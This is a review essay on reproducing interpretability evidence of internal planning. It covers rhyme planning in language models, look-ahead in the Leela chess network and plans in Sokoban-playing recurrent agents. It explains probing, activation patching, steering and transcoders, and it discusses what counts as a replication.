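# Reproducing evidence of internal planning in other neural networks: chess, Sokoban and rhyming verse

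## What a planning claim is and what it takes to reproduce one

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are good. No programmer writes the method that the trained network uses. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out that method by examining the network's internals, and one of its questions is whether networks plan.

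A language model outputs text one small piece at a time and a chess network outputs one move at a time, and neither process requires the network to settle anything beyond the next step. Between 2024 and 2025, however, researchers reported that some networks represent future steps and act on them: a chess network that used information about its own later moves, agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which internally represented a rhyme word before writing the line that ended in it.

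Each finding came from one network or a small group of them, and from one team's tools. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which reported the rhyme finding, describes its cases as "existence proofs", meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts in one model, with no guarantee that it operates in others. The field has little practice in establishing whether such a result holds for networks in general or only for one model or tool. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the vast majority of the field's research covers three families of models, and whether conclusions carry over from one family to another is an open question.

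### Inside a language model

The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words, word fragments or special characters such as the line break. It outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The example used here is a couplet from Lindsey and colleagues. Claude received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had to write a second line that rhymed. Its line ended in "starving rabbit".

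Inside the model, every token position has its own list of numbers, a vector, which starts out as a representation of the token itself. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth it is simply a sum:

x = e + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + …

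Here e is the token's starting vector, and a and m are the outputs of the two types of layer that alternate through the stack. Attention layers (a) move information between positions. Each consists of several attention heads, which read from one token's residual stream and write to another's. MLP layers (m, for "multi-layer perceptron") process the information at each position separately. The model's activations are all the numbers it computes along the way.

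In these models, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. If the activations at the line break contain something about "rabbit", attention heads at later positions can retrieve it while the model computes "like" or "starving". A plan would have to influence later words by a route like this. But attention heads at later positions can also retrieve information from "grab it" directly, so the model could work out a rhyme at the last moment without a plan and produce the same couplet.

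### Reading and changing activations

To tell these cases apart, researchers need to examine activations or intervene on them. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from activations. For example, a researcher could collect the activations at the line break for several hundred first lines and train a probe to predict how each second line will end. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) found in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that networks can encode linguistic properties even when their task does not need them.

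Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some of a model's activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. For the couplet, one would run the model on a first line ending in "pain", save the activations at the line break, and substitute them during a run on the carrot line. If the second line now ends in "rain", the activations at the line break carried the rhyme. An unchanged ending would show less. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains these methods to non-experts, treats an unchanged output as a sign that the information was elsewhere, and notes that researchers normally repeat the patch across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

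Steering is related to patching but less precise. The researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations without otherwise changing them. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) average the activations at the end of many lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtract the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". They then add the difference to a new line of the "sick" type to see whether the next line rhymes with "pain". If the added vector is too large, the output can turn into nonsense, and we can then learn very little from the disappearance of a rhyme.

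A probe or a steering vector needs a researcher who already knows what to look for. Nor does it help much to inspect neurons one by one, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explored a way around this: train an auxiliary model, a transcoder, to imitate one MLP layer with a much wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time. From the MLP's input h the transcoder computes

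z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), and then m̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

where f is a simple activation function, the W and b terms are learned numbers, and m̂ is the imitation of the MLP's output. Training penalises errors in m̂ and also penalises activity in z, so most entries of z are zero on any given input. Each entry is a feature, which ideally stands for one concept. A researcher works out which concept by looking at the texts that activate it most. A feature at the line break whose top texts all contain "rabbit" would be a candidate for a plan, and setting it to zero would show whether "rabbit" then disappears from the end of the line.

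In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones, which gives a sparser description but takes more computation. A sparse autoencoder also produces features, but it reconstructs the activations at a single place instead of imitating a layer. Researchers can use transcoder features to draw an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. All of these describe an imitation of the model, which may lack a feature for something the model represents, so Lindsey and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them by intervening in the original model.

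### Present, causal, and working backwards

Researchers can use these tools to establish three different things: that a network contains information about a future word, that this information causes the word to appear, and that it also affects the words before that one. Reports of planning have relied on each of these findings.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that finding information about a future output in a model's activations is not enough to show planning. If a model always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe on its activations at "2" could predict the coming "6" without error because the sequence is predictable. The model need only add two at each step, and never has to compute the 6 in advance.

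They also produced a less artificial case by repeating an experiment that Dong and colleagues published in 2025 as evidence of planning. The model gets the first sentence of a children's story and an instruction to continue with one sentence that introduces a new animal. A probe then uses the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict which of the four most common animals will appear. In Meta's Llama-3 8B, the probe reached an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 at nearly every layer. F1 is a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, and blind guessing among four animals would give about 0.25 at best.

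Hanna and Ameisen then patched the last-token activations at every layer, copying them from a second prompt that had led to a different animal into the run on the first prompt. If those activations held a plan for a fox, the model should have written "fox" in the patched run. The second prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested, and usually the original animal did not change at all. Perhaps the probe had picked up facts about the story's setting that make some animals likelier than others. The generated sentences fit that reading, since the description in a phrase like "a small, curious fox" would suit almost any animal. The patch covered only one token position, so it would have missed a plan spread over several, but the experiment does show that a good probe score is not enough to demonstrate a cause.

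Hanna and Ameisen therefore count a model as **forward planning** only if an internal representation causes its later output. Given an input of n tokens, that representation must make the model output a particular token or concept at position n + k, where k is greater than 1, so that at least one other token comes first.

A model can plan a word without that plan affecting the words before it. Suppose a model writing "The capital of Texas is Austin" already represents "Austin" when it has read only as far as "Texas", and deleting that representation stops it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. This would be forward planning, but "is" would have come next whatever the capital was called. **Backward planning** requires that the representation of the goal also shape the words leading up to it. In "an accountant", the coming noun determines the article. In the carrot couplet, "like a starving"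 sets up a comparison that can naturally end with "rabbit".

Backward planning is the more interesting claim and much harder to test. It is easy to show that steering towards a new rhyme alters the middle of a line, but that alone is weak evidence, because the new wording may prepare the new rhyme no better than the old wording did. Maar and colleagues address this by giving the model only the second line, with its last word removed, and letting it fill in the ending. If the line leads towards the rhyme, the model should produce a word with the right sound more often than chance.

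In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) use a different test. A feature must point to the future word, and suppressing it must change the next token, change at least one further token before the future word, and remove the future word from the output. Taken literally, this test excludes "an accountant", because when "an" is the next token, no further token comes before the noun. Yet Hanna and Ameisen, as well as Maar and colleagues, count choosing "an" because of a coming noun as backward planning, so two teams could agree on every measurement of the same model and still disagree about whether it plans.

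The alternative to planning is **improvisation**, in which the model writes the line token by token and picks a rhyme only when it has to write one. Nainani and colleagues classify a feature for "habit" as improvisation if suppressing it just before the last word changes the rhyme, but suppressing it earlier changes neither the rhyme nor the words before it. Improvisation can produce good verse, so the quality of the rhymes doesn't show whether the model planned. Improvisation is also hard to prove, because a search that finds no plan may have covered the wrong position or used a feature set that lacks the relevant feature.

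### Running the test again

Once a study has met the strictest of these standards in one model, researchers can follow it up in three ways. A **direct reproduction** repeats the original test on the same model with the same method to check the original measurement. A **replication** tests the same claim on another model or with another method, which gives evidence about how widely the claim holds. An **extension** uses the original system to test a further claim.

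The animal experiment shows why it is useful to keep these apart. Dong and colleagues had also used Llama-3 8B, so probing it again was close to a direct reproduction, and it succeeded. Probing Alibaba's Qwen3 models was a replication on other models, with mixed results. F1 was near 0.6 for the versions with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters and below 0.5 for the others. The patching was a replication by another method. It mostly failed to support the claim of a plan, so the interpretation did not hold up even though the measurement was sound.

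Direct reproduction requires access to the original network's activations. Anthropic offered Claude 3.5 Haiku to customers as a service but did not publish its weights, so nobody outside the company could record or change its activations. Maar and colleagues write that the rhyme finding "cannot be independently reproduced". They also blame the complexity of the tool, since training a cross-layer transcoder for even one model of modest size takes days on an expensive processor. Extensions of the original work face the same barrier. Every outside test of the rhyme finding is therefore a replication, which always differs from the original experiment in some way.

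A reproduction may change the model family, a line of models that one developer builds to a similar design, such as Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. It may also change the model's size, and then a failure in a small model may show only that planning takes more capacity than the model has. The tool matters because steering can work through any direction in the activations, whereas a transcoder is limited to the features it has learned. Prompts matter too. When Hanna and Ameisen tested the choice between "a" and "an", they had to put a finished example before each question because the models otherwise continued with something else. The measure can also determine the result, for instance when "craze" and "page" count as a rhyme under one scoring rule but not under another.

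These changes tend to occur together. Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to a small Gemma model and reached a different conclusion from the one about Claude, but they also used a different tool and a different test, so we can't attribute the disagreement to any one of the three changes. A replication that succeeds despite several changes is easier to interpret, as long as the new test is no easier to pass than the old one.

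It is also unclear how much must match before two networks share a mechanism. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways they might match. The minimal one is function, where something in each network does the same job, wherever it sits. The parts that do the job may also sit at a similar depth, emerge at a similar point in training, connect to other parts in a similar way, or correspond to a similar region of weight space. For rhyming, two models would match in function if each had activations, before the second line begins, that determine how that line ends. They would also match in position if those activations sat at the same token or a similar depth in each model.

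Trott tested this on one of the simplest known components, attention heads that look at the immediately preceding token. He used Pythia, an open family of language models, in four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine copies of each size that differed only in their random seed. The heads emerged at about the same time in all the models, after roughly 1,000 training steps or 2 billion tokens. Their position varied considerably more than their timing, even between copies of the same size. If such a simple component forms in different places in nearly identical networks, a rhyme plan could well form at the line break in one model family and at the last word of the first line in another. A researcher who patched only the line break would then wrongly conclude that the second family does not plan its rhymes.

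## Chess from 2024: look-ahead in the Leela network and its extensions

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reported that the network in Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, uses information about its own later moves when it chooses its current move. Leela is the strongest chess engine built on a neural network. Its network, unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku, is free for anyone to download. Other researchers have since repeated the tests and extended them.

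### The network without its search program

A chess engine normally searches for its move by playing out possible continuations on an internal board and comparing the results. Leela uses Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores the continuations that look best so far. Its neural network guides this search with two outputs. The policy gives a probability to every legal move, and the value estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

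The full Leela engine looks ahead because programmers gave it a search algorithm, so Jenner and colleagues removed the search and kept only the policy network. The network processes each position once, and the move with the highest probability is taken as its move. Any look-ahead must therefore happen within a single pass through the layers. The network still plays well without search. A bot that uses only a slightly smaller Leela policy network has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is below the best humans and far above most amateurs.

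The network's training gives some reason to expect look-ahead. It learned from the results of searches guided by an earlier Leela model, so training pushed it to produce in one pass the conclusions that a search had needed many passes to reach. It might have done this by learning to look ahead, or by accumulating a vast number of rules of thumb, such as that a knight attacking two pieces at once is usually well placed.

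The version they studied, T82-768x15x24h, is a transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads in each layer and about 109 million parameters. Leela has one position for each of the board's 64 squares, whereas a language model has one per token. Each square has its own vector of 768 numbers, and information can flow between any two squares in either direction. At the end, the network computes a move's score from just two of these vectors, those for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, called the target square. This suggested that the middle layers might store future moves in the vectors for those moves' squares.

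The original network takes as input the current position and the seven preceding positions of the game, but patching needs artificially altered positions, which have no game history. Jenner and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the network to give the same output with or without this history and used the fine-tuned version throughout. It matched the original in strength.

### The puzzles

The test positions came from Lichess puzzles, in which only one move keeps the player's advantage. The database lists the best continuation for both sides. In this literature, a "move" is a single turn by one player, so the 1st move is the player's, the 2nd is the opponent's reply and the 3rd is the player's follow-up.

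In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate. By itself, the first move just loses a knight, so it makes sense only if the player already foresees the rook move.

To collect more positions like this one, Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 puzzles with continuations of at least three moves. They discarded a puzzle if a much weaker Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves. They also required the main network to give at least 50% to each of those moves, and the weak network to give at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so that the line was more or less forced. This left 22,500 puzzles.

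The filter is sensible, because puzzles that a rule of thumb could solve are of little use for studying look-ahead. But it also changes the mix of positions. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move. This is usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there, as with the knight on g6, so the headline results are mostly about sacrifices.

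### Patching, attention heads and a probe

Patching requires a second position that resembles the first but has a different best move. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred variants of each puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving some other piece to an empty square. They kept variants in which the main network gave the old solution less than 10% probability while the weak network's output barely changed, and picked the one that changed the weak network's output least. They wanted changes that matter for tactical reasons a shallow rule would miss.

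They then ran the network on the original puzzle and replaced the vector of one square, at one layer, with the vector from the altered position. If p is the probability of the correct move, they measured the drop in its log odds,

log(p / (1 − p)).

In the knight puzzle, the two inputs differed on h6, so patching that square had the largest effect in an early layer, as expected. In the middle layers, the important square was h4, where the rook lands on the 3rd move. In the late layers, it was g6, from which the network reads the score of the knight move.

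The same sequence appeared across the dataset. At layer 10, patching the target square of the 3rd move lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers compared this with the largest effect from any of the 61 squares that had no special role in the puzzle, which averaged 0.55. This is a demanding comparison, because picking the largest of 61 effects inflates the baseline.

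If the network uses information stored at h4, that information has to reach g6 before the final layer. Patching the attention heads one by one identified a likely route, the layer 12 head L12H12. For each position, a head computes 64 × 64 weights that determine how much information flows from one square to another. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of L12H12's 4,096 weights was the one that controls the flow from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had much less effect. It is remarkable that one weight matters this much when the whole network computes about 1.5 million for each position. In most puzzles, the effect was smaller than 1.5, so L12H12 can't be the only route.

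Other heads have attention patterns that match how a particular type of piece moves. Jenner and colleagues inspected these patterns and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads among the network's 360. They suspected that these heads help compute what a piece would do after its future move, such as what a rook on h4 would attack. To test this, they used puzzles with more than three moves and blocked information leaving the 3rd move's target square, but only in heads for the type of piece that makes that move. They left open the connection back to the square the piece moves from, so that the network could still represent the move. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other piece types, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

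Finally, they trained a probe to read off the target square of the 3rd move. It has the same form as the calculation inside an attention head. Given the vector h₁ of the 1st move's target square and the vector h_y of some other square y, it computes a score

s(y) = (U h_y) · (V h₁) + c

where U, V and c are learned. A standard function called softmax then turns the scores of all the squares into probabilities. After layer 12 the probe named the correct square in 92% of puzzles it had not seen in training. The same kind of probe trained on a network with random weights managed 15%.

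### What these tests establish

The probe result is the least informative of these. In a forced puzzle, the position determines the 3rd move, so a probe might predict that move from the position alone, just as it might predict the next term of the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6. The comparison with a random network shows that the trained network computes some of what the probe needs to predict the move, but not that the network uses it.

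The patching and attention results show that the network uses the vector at h4, but they do not show exactly what the vector contains. It could be something like "the rook comes here after the pawn has taken". It could also be a fact about the present board, for instance that a rook can reach h4 and that the enemy king would be short of squares if it did. The test on the piece heads narrows this down, because the damage depends on blocking the heads for the piece that will actually move there. It does not rule out either reading, since a rook can often reach the square in the present position too.

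Leela also differs from a language model in that it receives every position as a fresh input. Nothing it computes while choosing the knight move carries over to its choice of the rook move, so it cannot plan forward in Hanna and Ameisen's sense. The claim about Leela is that information about a later move affects the present one, which is closer to backward planning.

Nearly all the effects were smaller in the 17% of puzzles where the 1st and 2nd moves land on different squares. For L12H12 the pattern reversed, and zeroing the other 4,095 weights did more damage than zeroing the one thought to carry the information. The target square of the 2nd move never mattered much in its own right, and Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. Perhaps the opponent's reply is obvious in puzzles selected for forced replies.

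The researchers list four limitations of their work. They have no precise description of the algorithm the network uses. They tested look-ahead along one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several lines. The positions they used are unusually complex, so the results don't show how much look-ahead matters in ordinary play. Finally, chess may favour look-ahead more than most tasks do.

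### How many moves ahead

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined how far ahead the network looks and whether it considers several lines of play. The study used the same fine-tuned network, adapted the released code and reused the main set of puzzles. Its plots for the 3rd move are in effect a direct reproduction and agree with the original ones, while the rest of the study extends the earlier work.

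Since sacrifices had behaved differently from other puzzles, Cruz first sorted the puzzles by where their moves land. Each move gets a digit, starting from 1. A move to a new square gets the next digit, and a move to an earlier square repeats that square's digit. The knight puzzle is a 112 because its first two moves land on g6 and its third on h4. A puzzle whose three moves land on different squares is a 123.

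The heads that mattered most differed greatly between the sorted groups. Patching L12H12 lowered the log odds by 0.73 on average in the 112 puzzles, the largest effect of any head in any three-move group, but its effect was weaker in the other groups. Two heads in layer 11 stood out in the 111 puzzles, where every move lands on the same square, and no single head stood out in the 122 and 123 puzzles. L12H12 was also more important when the line ended in checkmate, whereas L12H17 was more important when it did not. These results suggest that L12H12 is more specialized for sacrifices that lead to mate, although the averages over all puzzles make it look like a general channel for look-ahead.

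Patching the target square of the 5th move, the player's third, had a noticeable effect in most groups, though its size varied widely. The effect was strong in 11223 puzzles, where the player gives up pieces on two different squares and then makes the final move to a third. It was almost absent in 11233 puzzles, where the 5th move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to.

Cruz proposes a rule that covers both cases. In any stretch of three moves that begins and ends with the player, the last move has the most effect if the first two share a square, less if all three squares differ, and the least if the last two share a square. This held for moves 1 to 3 and 3 to 5, and partly for moves 5 to 7. If the rule is right, the network has learned one mechanism that works at several distances, which would be better evidence of real look-ahead than a separate trick for each distance. But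 the rule comes from the same results it is meant to explain, so it needs testing on new puzzles. It also has exceptions. In 12334 puzzles, L12H12 should mainly have carried information from the 5th move's square, but it carried information from the 3rd move's square instead.

The evidence for the 7th move is thin. Long puzzles are rare, so Cruz relaxed the filter to obtain 2,200. The weak network could now give the 1st move a probability of up to 20%, and the filter no longer took into account its prediction of the opponent's reply. Patching the 7th move's square had a small effect in most groups, and the probe did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. The paper's summary gives the network's reach as "up to seven moves ahead". That count includes the present move and the opponent's replies, so the 7th move is the player's fourth, six turns after the present one. The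 results for the 5th move are solid enough to extend the original claim, but those for the 7th are better read as showing where the effect fades out.

A probe could also read the opponent's 2nd and 4th moves from the activations with high accuracy, although patching the squares of those moves had no strong effect when no other move involved them. The network may use this information indirectly, in a way that patching one square at a time would miss, but so far there is only evidence that the information is present.

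### One line of play or several

A player can confirm that a promising move works by looking ahead along a single line, but choosing between two promising moves requires looking ahead along both. To test whether Leela does this, Cruz needed positions in which the network rates two first moves about equally.

Only 609 of 4,062,423 puzzles qualified. The network had to give each of two possible first moves a probability of at least 30%, and the reply and follow-up on each line at least 70%. The main line could not end in checkmate. The player's four target squares, two on each line, all had to be different, and the altered position used for patching had to damage both lines. The four groups in the published plots contain 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, so two fall below the minimum of 50 that the study applied elsewhere.

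If the network followed only one of the two lines, A, patching the square of the 3rd move in the other line, B, should not affect A's 1st move. But it often raised the odds of A's 1st move, and patching the square of A's 3rd move often raised the odds of B's 1st move. L12H12 carried information from the 3rd move to the 1st within each line but showed no significant transfer between the lines.

So the network does seem to use information about two continuations in the same pass, but this doesn't show that it compares them. The probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1, so anything that weakens support for B raises the probability of A. Two separate mechanisms, each supporting its own move and unaffected by the other, would therefore produce the same result. The effects were also smaller than in puzzles with one line, and in half or more of the positions the network already leaned noticeably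 towards one of the moves.

Cruz also wanted puzzles in which two different sacrifices each lead to mate. The Lichess database had none, so he used positions composed by hand. In one of them, the network chose neither mate, and L12H12 linked squares from different lines, unlike in the main experiment. Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

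### Puzzles solved in the middle layers and lost at the output

Both studies chose their main puzzles from those the network solves. That choice makes sense when looking for a mechanism, but it cannot show how often the mechanism determines the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, first released in August 2025) studies puzzles the network gets wrong. A later revision adds further controls.

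Their main tool is a version of the logit lens, a method for seeing what a network would output if it stopped early. They choose a layer, set the contributions of all later layers to zero, keep the rescaling steps that those layers would have applied, and feed the vectors of all 64 squares into the policy output. This gives a full set of move probabilities for each layer. They then had these policies play against each other and found that most of the playing strength appears in the last few layers. Counting layers from 0, the policy at layer 5 had a rating of 993, layer 11 had 1,117, layer 13 (the last but one) had 1,670, and the complete network had 2,268.

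In some puzzles, the correct move ranks first in a middle layer but no longer does at the end. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten" puzzles. Using nearly the same filter as before, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solves. They also required the network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played, so that it could find the rest of the solution.

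In one forgotten puzzle, Black can sacrifice the queen by capturing on b1. White has to recapture, and a Black rook then mates on a1. At layer 13, the queen capture has a probability of 57%. By the output, this has fallen to 35.99%, just below the 36.12% for a pawn move to b5, so the network plays the pawn move and misses the forced mate.

The same puzzle shows why a correct answer in a middle layer could be luck. The queen capture already had 63% after the first layer, long before the layers where earlier tests had found look-ahead. Early layers favour captures in general, and in this puzzle a capture happened to be correct.

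For this reason, Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three original tests on the forgotten puzzles. They measured changes in the log odds of the correct move, which still had some probability even though the network did not choose it.

- **Patching.** The target square of the 3rd move again stood out in the middle and late layers, with somewhat smaller effects than in solved puzzles. The researchers counted look-ahead as present if patching that square did more damage than 95% of patches to random squares. By this measure it was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for the test.
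- **Attention.** Zeroing the single weight in L12H12 lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, as it had in solved ones. In 61.6% of puzzles it did more damage than zeroing the other 4,095 weights together.
- **Probe.** The probe found the 3rd move's target square in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones.

They also tested whether the correct answer in the late layers depended on this information. In 2,068 forgotten puzzles, look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first at layer 13. Zeroing the one weight in L12H12 displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, against 9.8% for zeroing all the others. When the researchers also zeroed the corresponding weight in a second head, L13H3, the figure rose to 44.4%, against 7.5% for a comparable control. These figures are lower bounds because information can travel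 by other paths. They show that a good share of the lost solutions depended on look-ahead, but not that most did.

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that look-ahead works normally in these puzzles and that something else overrides it. The claim that it works normally is a little strong, given the smaller effects and the weaker probe. The value output, which shares the same 15 layers, is another reason for doubt. It gave the player an average winning chance of only 21.6% on forgotten puzzles, compared with 63.0% on solved ones, so the network's evaluation barely reflected that these positions were won. Still, the results are hard to explain unless some look-ahead information reaches the late layers and is then overridden.

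### What overrides the solution

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the final attention step, so only the last MLP layer could have displaced it. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead of the correct one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play, which would hurt it in puzzles even though it helps in most games.

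To measure it they borrowed formulas for concepts such as king safety from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. For a concept c, a layer's preference is the average change in c over its possible moves,

Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

where π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m. Early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent. Late layers gave more weight to the safety of their own king and to reducing the opponent's threats.

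They then steered the network by adding a vector at layer 13 that made it less sensitive to the opponent's threats. With this change, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. At the best setting for that set, the network newly solved 519 puzzles and failed 129 that it had solved before.

This is good evidence that a preference for safe moves contributes to the errors. It is weaker evidence that steering brings out solutions the network had already found, because steering with the same vector also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. Puzzle solutions tend to be aggressive, so a more aggressive network will solve more puzzles whether or not it had already found the answers.

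The network was trained to predict the outcome of a search, not to solve puzzles, so Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles to check whether the network had failed at its own task. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solution. The override is therefore a fault of the network, which the full engine corrects when given enough search.

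For the original claim, this means that finding look-ahead inside a network does not show that the network's moves result from that look-ahead. It also means that a wrong move is poor evidence that look-ahead was missing.

### One network, one codebase

Sandmann and colleagues used the original Leela network instead of the fine-tuned one and gave it the real history of each game. Altered positions have no real history, so they used the history of the position each one came from. They also repeated the patching with the fine-tuned network and found the same overall pattern. Their results on solved puzzles were similar to the published ones, with a probe accuracy of 90% compared with 92% in the original study. This removes one serious doubt about the 2024 result, that the fine-tuning might have created the effect.

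Some doubts remain, because both later studies build on the code that Jenner and colleagues released and use the same weak network and method for altering positions. Any mistake in these would pass from one study to the next. The published descriptions differ in at least one small detail. The appendix of the 2024 paper gives the limits for the weak network as 10% for the player's moves and 50% for the reply, while Cruz, like Sandmann and colleagues, describes the same filter with limits of 5% and 70%. The difference probably does not affect the conclusions, but someone who wrote the experiment from scratch would have had to notice it and test whether it mattered.

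None of these studies ran the look-ahead tests on a second chess network. Sandmann and colleagues did apply their logit lens to four other Leela networks, of different widths and with 10 or 15 layers, and found forgotten puzzles in every one. In their survey of earlier work, they cite only the 2024 study and Cruz as evidence of look-ahead in neural chess engines. For Go, they mention a 2023 study that used the logit lens on the network Leela Zero, but only to measure how far each layer's predictions diverged.

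*The Weight of Silence* (2026) examines a language model that reasons about chess positions in words or in hidden steps. At one layer, a method related to the logit lens identified the piece the model was about to name in its written reasoning roughly 94% of the time. This result is about upcoming words in a text, not later moves in a game, so it doesn't bear directly on the Leela result.

Others have replicated the look-ahead finding, which extends at least to the 5th move, but the evidence still comes from a single network. An obvious second network to test is the chess transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained in 2024 to play without search, which Jenner and colleagues describe as similar to Leela in design and strength. Given Trott's results, there is no reason to expect a head like L12H12 in the same place. But the board is the same in every chess network, so if look-ahead of this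 kind is general, patching h4 in the knight puzzle should matter in the second network too.

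## Sokoban from 2024: plans in separately trained recurrent agents

In Sokoban, unlike chess, the evidence comes from more than one network. Two teams each trained a network of the same design, and both reported that their network holds a plan that determines its moves. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found a plan but little sign of search. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) concluded that its agent searches from both ends of the problem at once. The first team later traced the plan in their agent to individual weights, which settles part of this disagreement.

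### The puzzle and the agent

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls, floor, boxes and targets. The player moves one square at a time, pushes boxes by walking into them, and must get every box onto a target. Boxes cannot be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Each level in these studies has four boxes and four targets in an 8 × 8 playing area. The levels come in three sets, called unfiltered, medium and hard, and the harder sets mostly contain levels that earlier agents failed to solve.

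Guez, Mirza and colleagues designed the agent, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). It learns by trial and error from rewards, such as one for putting a box on a target. It is "model-free", meaning it has no built-in simulator of the game and no search program like the one in the full Leela engine.

An LSTM is a network with a memory that it updates at every step. In a ConvLSTM, that memory is arranged in grids called channels. Each layer of the DRC has 32 channels, each with one number per board square. To update a square, the layer combines the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours, using the same small set of weights, called a kernel, everywhere on the board. Information therefore spreads mostly one square at a time, although an extra connection passes board-wide averages and maxima.

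In the name DRC(D, N), D is the number of layers and N is the number of ticks, or runs through those layers, before each move. DRC(3,3) runs three layers three times, which makes nine layers of computation before every move. The output of the top layer feeds into the bottom layer at the next tick. The memory carries over from one move to the next, so a DRC agent, unlike Leela, can keep a plan it made several moves ago.

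Guez and colleagues made trained DRC agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, and this extra computing time raised their success on medium levels by about 5%. A simpler LSTM did not improve, which suggested that the DRC used the time to work out a solution.

### Reading and changing the plan

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3), with 1.29 million parameters, for about 2 billion steps on 900,000 levels. It solved 99.3% of the unfiltered test levels and 76.6% of the medium ones. Six idle steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%, an increase close to the earlier result.

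They define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and set two conditions for saying that a network causally represents one. Let z be the agent's activations now, s a later state of the board, and a the action the agent will take in that state. There must be a simple model m, such as a linear probe, for which

a ≈ m(z, s)

on average over future steps. And when researchers alter z so that m predicts a different action, the agent must take that different action.

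Their main probe takes the activations at one square and predicts which way a box will next move from there, if any ever does. Applied to all the squares, it predicts the route of every box. On hard levels it reached an F1 score of 0.86, and it identified at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

For the second condition they edited the activations. If h is the vector of activations at a square and p is the probe's vector for the desired direction, they replaced h with

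h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

This is the smallest change that raises the probe's score for that direction to a chosen level α. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero. The agent then acted as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures involved pushes that would have left a box stuck against a wall. The researchers therefore also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box, which raised the success rate to 82.5%. Changes made using a similar probe for the agent's own movements had success rates of only 7.1% and 20.7% on the two measures.

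The 82.5% figure is generous because the edit had three chances to succeed. The test also covers less than the definition requires. The researchers edited the plan only at the square where the box, target or agent currently was, then looked at what the agent did. The result therefore mostly shows that the plan's entry for the current square controls the agent's current move. When they stopped enforcing a poor plan, the agent usually worked out a better one and followed it. They suspect that the unedited squares still held the old plan, which contradicted the edit.

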